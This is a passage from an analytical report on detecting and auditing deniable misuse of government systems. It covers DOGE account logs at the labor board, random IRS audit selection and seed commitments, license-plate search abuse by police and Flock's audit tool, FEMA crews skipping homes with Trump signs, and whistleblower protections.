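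For the period it covered, GAO found no evidence of access by the two DOGE staff. They had asked to use all seven of the Board's human resources systems, and Board officials said they had created accounts for two of them. The officials said the DOGE staff never collected their laptops or activated the accounts. GAO checked the sign-in logs of the main network accounts the staff would have needed and found no sign-ins.

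But the Board had deleted the accounts for the individual systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them, so GAO couldn't verify what those accounts had been able to do. According to the Board's paperwork, one of them had the power to purge documents from the personnel files. *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (beSpacific, 2026) excerpts a Wired article that concluded the Board had eliminated the records of what DOGE staff opened and when. GAO reported only that the deletion prevented it from checking the level of access. The sign-in logs survived.

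Agencies routinely delete the accounts of people who have left, and this deletion may have been routine too. With a witnessed log of changes to accounts and permissions, GAO could have verified what the accounts allowed even after the Board deleted them. For March, the log would have to include the decision to exempt an account from tracking, and it would not help if the person who set up the exemption could also skip that entry.

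The inspector general's inquiry has been slow. Michigan Public's *Labor watchdog opens investigation into DOGE whistleblower claims after NPR reporting* (2025) reported its start in May 2025, and it was still open in July 2026, according to Wired. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers the six months to March 31, 2026, includes no findings about DOGE but lists an unfinished recommendation from August 2025 that the Board log and track events to the federal standard. In the report, the office also objects to the Board's decision to accept a $600,000 cut to the inspector general's budget, when the office had asked for only $2.3 million, and warns that it could no longer maintain sufficient oversight. An overseer whose budget depends on the agency it oversees would be a poor choice to verify that the agency's log has not been altered.

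Other agencies have the same problem as the Board. For GAO's *DOGE* (September 2026), auditors asked six of them what DOGE teams had been able to access. Four reported that the teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, but didn't give GAO enough information to determine the extent of that access. The other two, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, did not answer the requests for that information.

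### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically for as long as they are in use. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and the organizations using the systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

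The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as benefits and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Six months is a short time to keep logs for detecting this kind of abuse. A person may not suspect anything until they have suffered several small burdens, and GAO took a year to finish its review of the labor board. The Act also doesn't require witnesses or published fingerprints, so an agency could comply with a log that its own administrators can edit. Under one of the Act's recitals, software for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI, so a system that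 picks people for tax audits might not have to keep these logs at all.

### Committing to a random choice

Some burdens, such as certain tax audits and airport searches, are supposed to be random. Random selection protects people from targeting, but it also lets an official who targets someone claim that the computer chose them, without having to give a reason.

Computers usually make random selections with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed and the same list of people always produce the same selection, so an auditor can repeat the draw later and check the names. But the auditor can't tell whether the operator tried other seeds first, because a seed chosen that way looks like any other number. If an office selects 1% of people, an operator who wants to select a particular person needs about 100 tries on average, which a computer can do in moments.

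Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in their 2017 law review article *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed commitments as a solution to this kind of problem. For a random audit, the procedure could be:

1. The agency fixes the list of eligible people and the selection software, and publishes commitments to both.
2. It picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to that as well.
3. After this, a public event that nobody controls, such as a lottery draw, supplies a second number.
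4. The agency combines the two numbers into the seed and makes its selection.
5. Later, it reveals the secret number, the list and the software to an auditor, who checks them against the commitments and repeats the draw.

The public number stops the agency from trying out seeds in advance, and the secret one keeps everyone else from working out who will be audited. Kroll and colleagues also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an agency prove it had followed the committed procedure without revealing the confidential parts.

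The agency must also be unable to discard a draw. An operator who dislikes the result could report a technical fault and draw again, so the log must record every draw, including failed ones. It must also record any later decision to shrink the sample, which is where the US tax authority went wrong.

### The audits of Comey and McCabe

In July 2022 the New York Times reported that the IRS had put two of Donald Trump's best-known adversaries through rare and very intrusive audits. The IRS audited the 2017 return of James Comey, the FBI director whom Trump fired in May 2017, and the 2019 return of Andrew McCabe, Comey's deputy, whom the attorney general fired in March 2018. Both audits were part of the National Research Program, which examines randomly selected returns in detail to measure how well people comply with tax law. The Times put the odds of the IRS choosing both men at about 1 in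 82 million, according to Curry's *Former IRS Officials Skeptical of Foul Play in Comey, McCabe Audits*.

Besides the odds, an account from Trump's former chief of staff John Kelly gave some reason for suspicion. Kelly told the Times that Trump had wanted the IRS to investigate both men, along with other perceived enemies. Trump said he knew nothing about the audits. Charles Rettig, the IRS commissioner at the time and a Trump appointee, told investigators that he had never discussed the selection with the administration and had no part in it, The Washington Times (2022) reported.

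Federal Times noted that TIGTA, the inspector general for the IRS, investigated the program but did not name either man in its report. TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) summarizes the findings. TIGTA concluded that the IRS had randomly selected its first samples of more than 10,900 returns for the two tax years, and it found no misconduct. The IRS had given the key decisions to an outside contractor before the draw, which worked somewhat like a commitment, and the software contained no malicious code to force anyone's selection.

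However, a programming error had, since 2010, made the software return to an earlier place in its file of random numbers instead of continuing to the next one. According to The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits*, the error changed which returns the IRS selected, but TIGTA did not find that anyone had used it to target people.

The IRS didn't have the resources for so many audits, so it cut the samples to 4,000 returns with a second random draw. The more serious weakness was that this time officials did not document the new seeds beforehand. TIGTA warned that someone could have picked seeds to keep specific people in the samples.

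Anyone free to retry seeds could easily have kept a chosen return in the sample. Across both years, about 37% of the returns in the first sample were kept (4,000 of 10,900). Keeping one named return would therefore have taken about 2.7 tries on average, and keeping two, one from each year, would have taken between five and six in total if each year had its own seed. The true figures may differ, since the IRS divides taxpayers into groups and may not have cut every group by the same proportion.

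An independent contractor repeated the IRS's selection process and confirmed that it was random, according to Accounting Today's *Comey and McCabe weren't targeted for tax audits, TIGTA finds*. This is useful evidence that nobody added a name by hand. But repeating a draw with its recorded seed can't show how many other seeds were tried first. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, concluded that TIGTA's findings contradict the claim of political motives but don't fully clear the selection process.

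Still, retrying seeds would explain very little of a coincidence with odds of 1 in 82 million. It could only keep people already in the first sample, where TIGTA found no sign of manipulation. About 13% of honest second draws (0.37 × 0.37) would have kept both men anyway, so cheating at that stage could have raised their chances only about sevenfold. Eric Toder, a former Treasury and IRS research official, told The Hill that nobody could definitively rule out interference with the second draw, but that he was "99.99 percent sure" there was none.

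The odds were also less impressive than they sounded. The IRS sorts taxpayers into 88 groups and samples high earners much more heavily. The Washington Times reported that in the groups most likely to be audited, the chance was 1 in 138 for 2017 and 1 in 202 for 2019. Comey's and McCabe's groups are not public, but if both men were in the most heavily audited ones, the odds of the IRS choosing both were about 1 in 28,000.

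A second correction applies to any calculation made after someone notices a coincidence. The Times worked out the chance for these two men because the IRS had audited them, but many other pairs would have been just as newsworthy. Suppose Trump had a hundred critics of similar prominence. If each return had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of selection, as the Times's figure implies, the chance that at least two of the hundred would face one of these audits over the two years is about 1 in 4,000. If all hundred belonged to the most heavily sampled groups, it would be about one in three. The real number is probably between these, a range too wide to support or dismiss an accusation.

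These calculations would have been unnecessary if the IRS had committed to a secret number for the second draw and then combined it with the result of a later lottery named in advance. TIGTA could then have repeated the draw and ruled out retries. More simply, the IRS could have used the first draw to put the returns in each group in random order. When the money ran short, it could have audited them from the top of each list until it reached 4,000, without needing a new seed.

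An AI model gives an operator more to adjust than a seed does. An IRS pilot program uses AI to select returns for these same research audits, and GAO found that the agency had not finished documenting several elements of the selection models, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. The IRS would have to commit to such a model and its settings as well as the seed, because an operator could otherwise try different versions of the model until one selected the person they wanted to audit.

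## Does anyone find misuse by reading the logs?

A log that nobody can secretly alter is useful only if somebody reads it. The best evidence on whether anyone does comes from American police. The company Flock Safety runs a network of more than 120,000 roadside cameras that use image recognition to read license plates. An officer can search for a plate number without a warrant and see where the cameras have recorded the car. The system records who made each search and when, and usually the reason they gave.

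These are abuses of surveillance access, not administrative penalties. In most known cases, officers secretly followed people they knew, often former partners, and the AI only read the license plates. But like a hostile clerk in a benefits office, these officers had legitimate access, used it for a private purpose, and could offer an innocent reason for any one search. A few cases are closer to this report's subject. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, lists sheriff's deputies in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, who searched for one man's car more than 100 times, allegedly because he had filed a complaint against one of them. According to the same database, police in Akron, Ohio, gave "activist recording" as the reason for tracking a prominent activist who had criticized them.

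### What the logs held and who could see it

The website Have I Been Flocked? collects these records, and its guide *How to Request Audit Logs* describes several kinds of log. An agency's organization log lists searches by its own staff, with the officer's name, the plate, the reason and any case number. Its network log lists other agencies' searches of its cameras. Some agencies also publish a heavily redacted log online. An event log shows administrative changes, such as new users and edits to "hotlists" of wanted plates.

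The agency whose employee ran a search therefore holds the fullest record of it. Residents and reporters can request that record under public records laws, but Have I Been Flocked? reports that agencies often resist, and quotes a guide in which Flock tells them to consider redacting plates, reasons and case numbers.

For a long time, few people seem to have read the logs closely. City of Berkeley (2026) describes another California city where a setting allowed more than 250 agencies to make about 600,000 unauthorized searches over more than a year. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that the stated reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches was "cj", "stolen" or "inv". One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason without anyone noticing.

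### What outsiders found

The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that Marci Bakely of Jefferson, Georgia, couldn't understand how her former boyfriend, the police chief of a nearby town, always knew where she had been. He eventually told her in a text that he had used Flock. She believed he had looked up her plate only once, but months later she entered it on Have I Been Flocked and found hundreds of searches over about 13 months, many between midnight and 4 a.m. A judge denied her a restraining order for lack of evidence, but state investigators later arrested the chief on charges that included stalking. He died before trial.

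Outsiders exposed other cases too. An officer in Berkeley, Illinois, resigned during an investigation that began when someone found their own plate on the same website, according to the Institute for Justice. In Louisiana, a reporter's inquiry led a sheriff's office to fire a deputy who had searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. By August 2026, The Washington Post had counted at least 50 officers charged or accused by authorities over misuse of plate readers, 46 of them in cases involving Flock.

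In December 2025 Flock removed officers' names and the plates they searched from the network logs. A company email quoted in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025), an article on Have I Been Flocked, said the reasons officers typed would also be removed, "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety". The concern is reasonable, since a plate in a published log might warn a suspect, but the change also applied to the copies that police agencies receive. Six months earlier Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had written that every search and its reason would be preserved permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose camera was included.

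The agency that made a search still has the full record. A city whose cameras were searched can see which agency did it, but can no longer identify the officer or the target. New network logs also lack the typed reasons for searches. In July 2025 police in Berkeley, California, audited their own data and found that outside agencies had searched it using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies. A city repeating that audit on the new logs would have to rely on the category the searching officer picked from a menu.

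### A tool that reads the logs

Flock's users run millions of searches a month, too many for supervisors to read. In April 2026 the company released Audit Assistance, which, according to Police Magazine, continuously looks for search patterns "outside an agency's typical usage" and shows them to the agency's administrators. It can flag repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by an officer who is off duty. According to Techlicious, it can also flag searches for the same plate under several case numbers.

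The Georgia Bureau of Investigation (GBI) then charged at least 17 people between July and mid-November 2026. GBI (2026) announced the first five, all former Albany police officers, on July 6. In August it announced charges against four former employees of the Savannah police. Five more cases involved a dispatch supervisor, a former 911 director, a former county officer, a senior corrections agent and a prosecutor's investigator who, according to GBI, still had access through his previous employer. A sheriff's deputy turned himself in on September 1, as reported in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Clayton County deputy arrested for alleged misuse of Flock system* (2026). WSB-TV's *2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras* (2026) covers the latest two, former officers in Norcross and Forest Park. The station has reported arrests or investigations of at least 40 Georgia officers.

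Others lost their jobs or were disciplined without facing charges. Savannah fired six employees, two more than the GBI charged, and DeKalb County suspended eight, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC.

The GBI attributes 11 of its 17 cases to internal audits, but it doesn't say which of those audits began with the new tool. Flock credits the tool in Albany, and Savannah's mayor credited Flock's audit software in that city. Elsewhere, departments may have started reading their logs because of the news coverage instead. A person quoted in The Daily Signal's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* suggests that Georgia has so many cases because it got the tool first. If so, other states probably have similar misuse that nobody has found yet.

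On August 13, Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that all law enforcement customers would have to adopt Audit Assistance by the end of the year. More than a third had already done so voluntarily. Flock would also automatically suspend any account whose activity met certain criteria for abnormal behavior until an administrator reviewed it. Officers would have to enter a case code for every search except in emergencies, and an administrator would review those emergency searches afterward.

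### Are the ACLU's objections right?

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called most of these changes inadequate the same day. Flock had tried in 2025 to block improper searches by checking the reason officers gave, but officers found they could get approval by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe" (ACLU, 2026). Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, which the ACLU argues only gave officers a list of acceptable answers.

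A menu of search reasons doesn't stop dishonest officers from choosing a false one. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, allegedly labeled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, a reason any menu would have allowed. A menu can even make an audit harder, because it removes careless entries, such as "hehehe," that can reveal misuse. The Akron officers might have picked "investigation" if they had been given a list.

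A case number is more useful than a reason because an auditor can look up the case. Jay Stanley, an ACLU analyst, told The Washington Post that requiring one for every search could "make lying harder and detection easier". In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group found that fewer than 3% of searches were linked to a criminal case. But Flock didn't promise in its announcement that anyone will compare the new codes with real case files, and an officer could enter the number of an unrelated case. Audit Assistance partly avoids this problem by analyzing repetition and timing, which an officer can't disguise by choosing a better reason.

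The ACLU also objects, correctly, that nobody outside Flock has evaluated the tool. Arrests show only how many people it helped to catch. Without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can say whether it catches 95% of them or 5%. The objection also undermines a common defense of Flock, that misuse is rare. The count of about 40 cases includes only those that came to light, and about three quarters of agencies had not turned the tool on when an investor in the company told The Washington Post that this was "an infinitesimally small number" among hundreds of thousands of officers.

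An audit that finds no misuse can still be uninformative if its sample is small. Goin's *Biannual Flock Audit* (2026) reports that police in Lincoln, California, checked 15 randomly selected searches and found them all legitimate. If 1% of the department's searches were improper, a random sample of 15 would include none of them 86% of the time.

### Estimating the share that a tool catches

An auditor could measure the detection rate by planting test cases. With permission from someone outside the agency, a few officers would imitate misuse by searching for the auditor's own cars, so that nobody's privacy suffers. The supervisors who review the flags must not know about the test, because it also measures how often they dismiss correct flags. If the tool flags 80% of the planted cases and supervisors pursue half of those, the agency catches 40%.

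Suppose the auditor plants 60 cases and the agency catches 45. The estimated detection rate is 75%, with a range of about 64% to 86% from chance alone. That estimate covers only the kinds of misuse the auditor thought to plant. A tool might catch every officer who looks up the same car 600 times but miss every officer who looks up a critic once under a plausible case number. The auditor should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of misuse.

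The other method is an independent review of a random sample. Suppose a state has 10,000 users and the tool has identified 50 who misused the system:

1. Outside reviewers pick 1,000 of the other 9,950 users at random.
2. They compare each person's searches with case files and duty rosters, and ask about any that don't fit.
3. They find, say, 10 more misusers. That implies about 100 among all 9,950.
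4. The tool therefore caught about 50 out of 150, or a third.

The range is wide, from about 21% to 51%, because the reviewers found only 10. The true rate is probably lower than the estimate, since reviewers will also miss some misuse. Sampling users works better than sampling individual searches because a suspicious pattern may appear only over several months.

An easier check would be to run the tool on old logs and see whether it flags misusers whom victims or reporters have already exposed. But most of these cases were blatant, and Flock may have designed the tool with them in mind.

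An evaluation should count false alarms as well. In Surprise, Arizona, the police put an officer on leave for two weeks after an audit, then cleared him. He had opened the system through a browser bookmark, which made it look as if he kept searching for the same car, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Surprise Police officer cleared in license plate reader system review*. Flock has about 140,000 active users a month. If one in a thousand misuses the system, and the tool catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 1,500 people, and only about 7% of them will have misused it. Supervisors who see that many false alarms may start dismissing real cases.

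When an agency dismisses every flag, the result is also hard to interpret. FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals* describes a police department that reviewed 32 flagged searches and judged all of them legitimate, without explaining why they had been flagged. The tool may have been wrong 32 times, or the department may have been lenient with its own staff.

### When the whole agency does it

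Even a very accurate version of Audit Assistance would miss misuse that is common across an agency, because it compares people with the usual habits of their own agency. If one officer in a department of 40 looks up five members of a protest group every month and nobody else does, that officer stands out. But if a supervisor tells all 40 officers to do it, the searches become normal and the tool has no reason to flag them, though it might flag an officer who refused.

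A group can also divide up the work. If ten deputies share 100 searches for a complainant's car, each makes only ten.

The digital rights group EFF found a less sinister, agency-wide practice in which police used license plate searches to check parents' statements about where they lived. The agencies defended it, and one said it searched only when it suspected a false statement. Whether or not the practice was proper, it came to light because an outside group asked about it. A tool that looks for employees whose searches differ from their colleagues' would not have flagged it, because the whole agency worked this way.

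Comparing agencies would reveal a department that looks up protesters much more often than similar departments, even if all its officers behave alike. Flock has the data to do this, but Langley told Forbes in 2025 that he didn't think it was the company's job "to police the police". A state auditor could do it instead. If every agency misuses searches in the same way, though, the comparison won't show it, and the auditor would have to check the searches against the law.

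Flags also go to the agency's own administrators, who may be involved in the misuse. Bakely's former boyfriend ran his department. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective with misconduct for allegedly misusing Flock while investigating another officer for misusing it. The contractor may also run searches. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* counts more than 1,000 searches of one Georgia police department's cameras by Flock-affiliated accounts in 2025, and alleges that the company redacts the identities of some of its own users in the logs it gives customers. Staff may have had good reasons for those searches, such as testing, but the department couldn't check.

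Access logs would probably be less useful for finding deniable penalties than for finding stalking. A stalker who wants to know where someone is every day makes hundreds of searches, but a clerk who wants to delay a critic's permit may need to open the file only once, which is part of the job. An auditor can use the logs to catch a clerk opening files from other people's caseloads, but to find misuse in the clerk's own cases, the auditor would have to look for patterns in the delays and overrides.

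### Letting people see who looked

Bakely recognized the searches as misuse immediately because she knew who was making them and why. An auditor would have needed to learn about the relationship first. This is the main advantage of showing people who has looked at their data. Have I Been Flocked covers only logs that agencies have released, so finding no results there doesn't prove that nobody looked.

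Estonia has an official service of this kind, a data tracker on the state portal that shows residents which public bodies have requested their personal data from connected databases, and when. If an office they have never dealt with has looked them up, they can ask why. However, the tracker covers only databases whose owners have connected them, it may not show when an agency's staff view data the agency already holds, and the authorities can hide some lookups to protect investigations. Delaying disclosure by several months would address many of the concerns about investigations, including Flock's, while still letting most people see the record eventually.

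Even a complete tracker would be more useful against snooping than against small penalties. It could show a permit applicant that the permit office opened her file on Tuesday, as she would expect. To detect a penalty, she would also need to know that somebody moved her file to the back of the queue.

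## Will people inside the institution report it?

If somebody moves a permit applicant's file to the back of the queue, a colleague may notice. Colleagues may also be the only source of evidence for a supervisor's spoken order. The fullest recent example of employees reporting a small political penalty, at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), involved a group chat and a survey app but no AI.

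### The crew that skipped homes with Trump signs

After Hurricane Milton hit Florida in October 2024, FEMA sent crews door to door to tell people what aid they could claim. Most people apply online or by phone, so a household that crews skipped could still get aid if it knew to ask. Crews often had good reasons to skip a house, such as a locked gate, a loose dog or a sign threatening to shoot trespassers.

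The Office of Special Counsel (OSC)'s *Complaint for Disciplinary Action* (2025) gives the government's version of what happened in Highlands County. OSC is a federal agency that protects whistleblowers and enforces the Hatch Act, which limits political activity by federal employees. According to the complaint, Marn'i Washington took charge of Crew 33 around October 20. On October 22, before the crew started canvassing, she told its members to avoid homes with Trump campaign signs. That same day, two of them recorded that they had skipped properties because of a "Trump flag". On October 26, she repeated the instruction in the crew's chat, in a list of "best practices". The chat also advised the crew to avoid coffee and salty food, according to The Daily Wire's *FEMA Official Ordered Relief Workers To Skip Houses With Trump Signs*.

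The first complaint came two days after the first instruction. In a letter to Senator Katie Britt, FEMA (2024) says that a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) employee who had volunteered to help with the hurricanes complained to TSA managers on October 24. TSA's investigators passed the complaint to FEMA's internal affairs office on October 28, which sent it to OSC the same day. FEMA's headquarters decided to let the investigation finish. On October 29 a FEMA manager phoned Washington, who denied giving the instruction. She said she had told the crew to avoid homes with signs such as "no trespassing" or "shoot on sight".

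The Daily Wire reports that the instruction disappeared from the chat a few days after Washington posted it, but employees had kept screenshots. FEMA headquarters learned of them on November 7, the press reported the story on November 8, and FEMA fired Washington on November 9.

An employee complained within two days of the first instruction, and FEMA fired the supervisor 12 days after receiving the complaint. For most of that time the agency had only the crew's word against the supervisor's, until screenshots resolved the dispute. It may also have helped that the first person to complain had a job at another agency and could tell managers there.

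### The supervisor's account

Washington has explained the instruction in several ways. In The Federalist's *FEMA Employee Fired For Bypassing Homes With Trump Signs* (2024), she said FEMA's guidelines recommended avoiding streets where crews met hostility, and the hostile homes her team encountered happened to have Trump signs. She also said she was following orders. The Washington Examiner's *FEMA under Biden politically discriminated against Americans* cites an interview in which she said homes with Harris and Biden signs had been skipped too. In 2026 she told The Washington Post that her team avoided a home only if it had both a Trump sign and another indication of hostility, according to Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes*.

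Some of this is plausible. FEMA's workers faced threats that month, after Trump falsely claimed the agency's money had gone to illegal migrants. The agency's field guide told workers to leave if they felt threatened by "hostile" people, but Racket News' *FEMA Workers Improperly Collected Data About Politics of Disaster Victims* points out that the guide never defined the word. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FEMA crew broke law by skipping homes with Trump signs*, a former senior official says the crew leader felt unsafe and "made her own way" because nobody was giving good guidance.

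OSC counters that no crew member had made a written report of a safety problem at a home with a Trump sign. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because FEMA had no formal system for reporting threats. The timing is harder to explain. The crew had not yet visited anyone on October 22, so the instruction can't have been a response to how residents had treated it. Notes such as "Trump sign no entry per leadership" also mention no warning sign besides the Trump sign itself. Cohen's *An investigation into FEMA didn't fit Trump's narrative* reports that investigators also found that her superiors had given no such order.

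Her motive is still uncertain. A supervisor could have given the same instruction out of fear or spite, and the residents would have lost the visit either way.

### Why an audit would have missed it

In August 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, confirmed that the crew had broken the law and FEMA policy, and counted 11 homes that workers had skipped because of Trump signs. After the two hurricanes, FEMA's crews had canvassed 744,288 homes and other sites and made no contact at 555,374 of them (about 75%).

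With a base rate that high, 11 homes make no visible difference. Even if every visit were independent, the total number of missed contacts would vary by about 375 in either direction by chance. If the 11 homes were typical, about eight would have had no contact anyway, so about three households missed a conversation because of the instruction. An auditor with a list of every home that had a Trump sign would be little more likely to notice, because three extra missed contacts would be within the normal variation for a list of only two dozen homes.

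The recorded categories were no help either, because workers had filed the skipped homes under neutral headings such as "Private Property". But according to the inspector general's report, as quoted by Wheeler in *Daily Wire Bombshell Leads To Report Finding FEMA Illegally Skipped Trump Supporters' Homes*, they also typed Trump's name in the notes field in all 11 cases. A search of the notes for "Trump" would have found the first entries on the evening of October 22. Nobody ran one, and FEMA did not require crew leaders or senior officials to review the notes.

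The workers were probably frank because they thought the order was legitimate, or because they wanted a record that it wasn't their idea. A crew that wanted to hide the reason could have written "locked gate", or nothing, since FEMA didn't require an explanation. So 11 is a minimum, and employees told The Daily Wire that the crew had skipped at least 20 homes.

The proposed reforms could make this kind of evidence rarer. In its own review, the DHS Privacy Office recommended replacing free-text notes with standard menus, so that canvassers could no longer record anyone's politics. This would protect residents' privacy and prevent a future operator from compiling a list of political opponents from the notes. But a worker given the same order would then pick "private property" from the menu, and an investigator would find nothing unusual. The inspector general also wanted more uniform records,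 but asked that they include the reason for each skipped home. A menu with an entry for "told to skip by a supervisor" might protect privacy and still preserve evidence of the order.

### Was it systematic?

In a March 2025 letter, Cameron Hamilton, then running FEMA under President Trump, wrote that the agency's first inquiry had found "no evidence that this was a systemic problem" (quoted in *54 Members of Congress Joined Letter Demanding Answers About Political Discrimination*, Rep. Buchanan's office, 2025). Hamilton told Cohen that investigators had screened tens of thousands of records. FEMA fired three more employees, mainly for poor supervision or for misleading the investigators.

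Former FEMA officials told Cohen that DHS leaders weren't satisfied and ordered a second investigation. The Privacy Office ran this one and covered all four years of the Biden administration, whereas the first had covered only the 2024 hurricane season. It found 102 notes it considered improper: three in 2021, 22 in 2022, nine in 2023 and 68 in 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reports that about 15% concerned Trump and more than 80% guns. The Privacy Office concluded that FEMA had violated the Privacy Act and bypassed homes unfairly, and that similar practices in several disasters revealed "systemic issues". Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, went further and accused FEMA employees of having "systematically refused" to visit people whose signs they disliked.

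The problem may have extended beyond one crew. In November 2024, one worker wrote that they hadn't left a FEMA brochure because of a political flyer. Many people who skip a home for a bad reason won't write the reason down, so there could be more cases than the notes record. Washington said the practice extended to the Carolinas, and a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley cites a New York Post report in which an unnamed former official called it an open secret at FEMA.

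However, workers could write a note about a home without skipping it, and the Privacy Office's report doesn't show that anyone lost aid because of a note. The Washington Times reported that someone else eventually visited the bypassed homes. Workers may have had good safety reasons for mentioning guns. A senior FEMA official who discussed the review with Roman Jankowski, the head of the Privacy Office, told Cohen that Jankowski seemed to have already reached a conclusion.

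Part of the disagreement is over the word "systemic". If it means that the agency's rules allowed this to happen, the evidence is strong, because the crews had no Hatch Act training before they deployed, the guide was vague and nobody had to read the notes. If it means that FEMA made a practice of avoiding Trump supporters, the evidence is weak, and even the Privacy Office found no directive from the agency's leaders. Counts were higher in election years, but crews probably also knocked on more doors, because very large hurricanes hit in 2022 and 2024. Without the number of visits in each year, nobody can tell whether the rate rose.

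A small number of recorded cases also doesn't show that an incident was isolated. Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA at the time, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that 11 homes among more than 744,000 visits reinforced her confidence that the incident was isolated. But those visits include an unknown number of skipped homes where the worker recorded no reason, or a false one.

The inspector general tried to check other disasters and couldn't. His office requested the canvassing records in March 2025, but FEMA was slow to provide access. In September, the contractor that supported the records system shut it down because Noem had not acted on FEMA's request to fund the contract. A month later, she announced the Privacy Office's findings. The funding delay may have been a bottleneck rather than an attempt to hide anything, since she personally had to approve all spending above $100,000. FEMA told the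 inspector general that it would need a new contract to restore the data.

Democrats make the reverse accusation about disaster aid under Trump. Government Executive cites a media report that Trump had approved 89% of funding requests from states with a Republican governor and two Republican senators, against 23% for states with Democratic leadership. The damage may have differed between states, so the gap alone doesn't prove bias. But finding the gap didn't require a whistleblower, because decisions about whole states are large and public.

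### Where employees can report

An American federal employee who sees something like the FEMA instruction can tell a manager, Congress, OSC or the agency's inspector general, an official who audits and investigates the agency from inside. The law protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of law, an abuse of authority or certain other kinds of wrongdoing. The violation doesn't have to be large, so reports of small, deniable penalties can qualify.

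An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to OSC and then take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), a tribunal for federal employment disputes. The Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* says this process was a costly ordeal even before the recent changes.

Since January 2025 these bodies have become much less independent of the president. Trump dismissed a large group of inspectors general that month, and in February he fired the head of OSC, Hampton Dellinger. A judge reinstated Dellinger a day before OSC filed its complaint against Washington (Richer 2025), so an official whom Trump was trying to remove was prosecuting bias against Trump's supporters. In March an appeals court let the firing take effect, and Dellinger dropped his case. Trump also removed a member of the MSPB, and the Supreme Court let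 the removal stand while the lawsuit continued (Washington Examiner, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*).

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to reach the members of dozens of similar bodies, though the Court did not decide their cases (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) names the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) among the independent agencies in its account of the ruling.

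Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general who confirmed the FEMA case, kept his job through the firings, but he told Congress in March 2026 that DHS officials had denied his office information in 11 cases. Employees might also hesitate to trust him because a panel of federal investigators substantiated allegations in 2024 that he had abused his authority, mostly in an investigation of former employees who had filed whistleblower complaints against him.

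A second change weakens some employees' protection. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for federal agencies, created a job category called Schedule Policy/Career for career employees who influence policy. OPM has estimated that it could cover about 50,000 jobs. The president decides by executive order which positions to move into it. People in those positions can't appeal to the MSPB if they are fired. OPM's *Prohibited Personnel Practices for Schedule Policy/Career Employees* (2026) confirms that they also can't ask OSC to correct retaliation, and that their own agency enforces the rules against it instead.

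Scott Kupor, OPM's director, says in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* that "the whistleblower protections are there". The ban on retaliation remains, but if the agency's leaders are the ones using AI to impose the penalties, a whistleblower would have to ask them, or people who answer to them, for protection. The Schedule Policy/Career category could well include the people who write instructions for administrative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that the government interprets the category to cover work with proposed regulations, guidance or other nonpublic policy proposals, and a draft prompt for a benefits system might count as guidance. Unions are challenging the rule in court.

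Employees of federal contractors have separate protection when they report an abuse of authority related to the contract to an inspector general, Congress or certain other officials. If their employer retaliates, they can complain to the inspector general. State and city employees depend mostly on state laws, which vary a lot.

New American AI laws offer little help here. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain safety staff at companies that build the most advanced models when they report violations of the law itself or dangers from catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An engineer who found a sentence about party members in the prompt for a benefits system would be reporting something much smaller. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be more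 useful because it would protect employees and contractors who report any violation of federal law in the development or use of AI.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more kinds of people, including civil servants, contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees and former employees. They can report inside the organization or directly to an outside authority. They can go to the press only under certain conditions, such as when they have good reason to think the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer or someone may destroy the evidence. If a whistleblower then suffers a penalty at work, the employer has to prove it had another reason. This rule helps because retaliation is often deniable too. A manager can give a whistleblower worse shifts or a slower promotion and blame routine practice.

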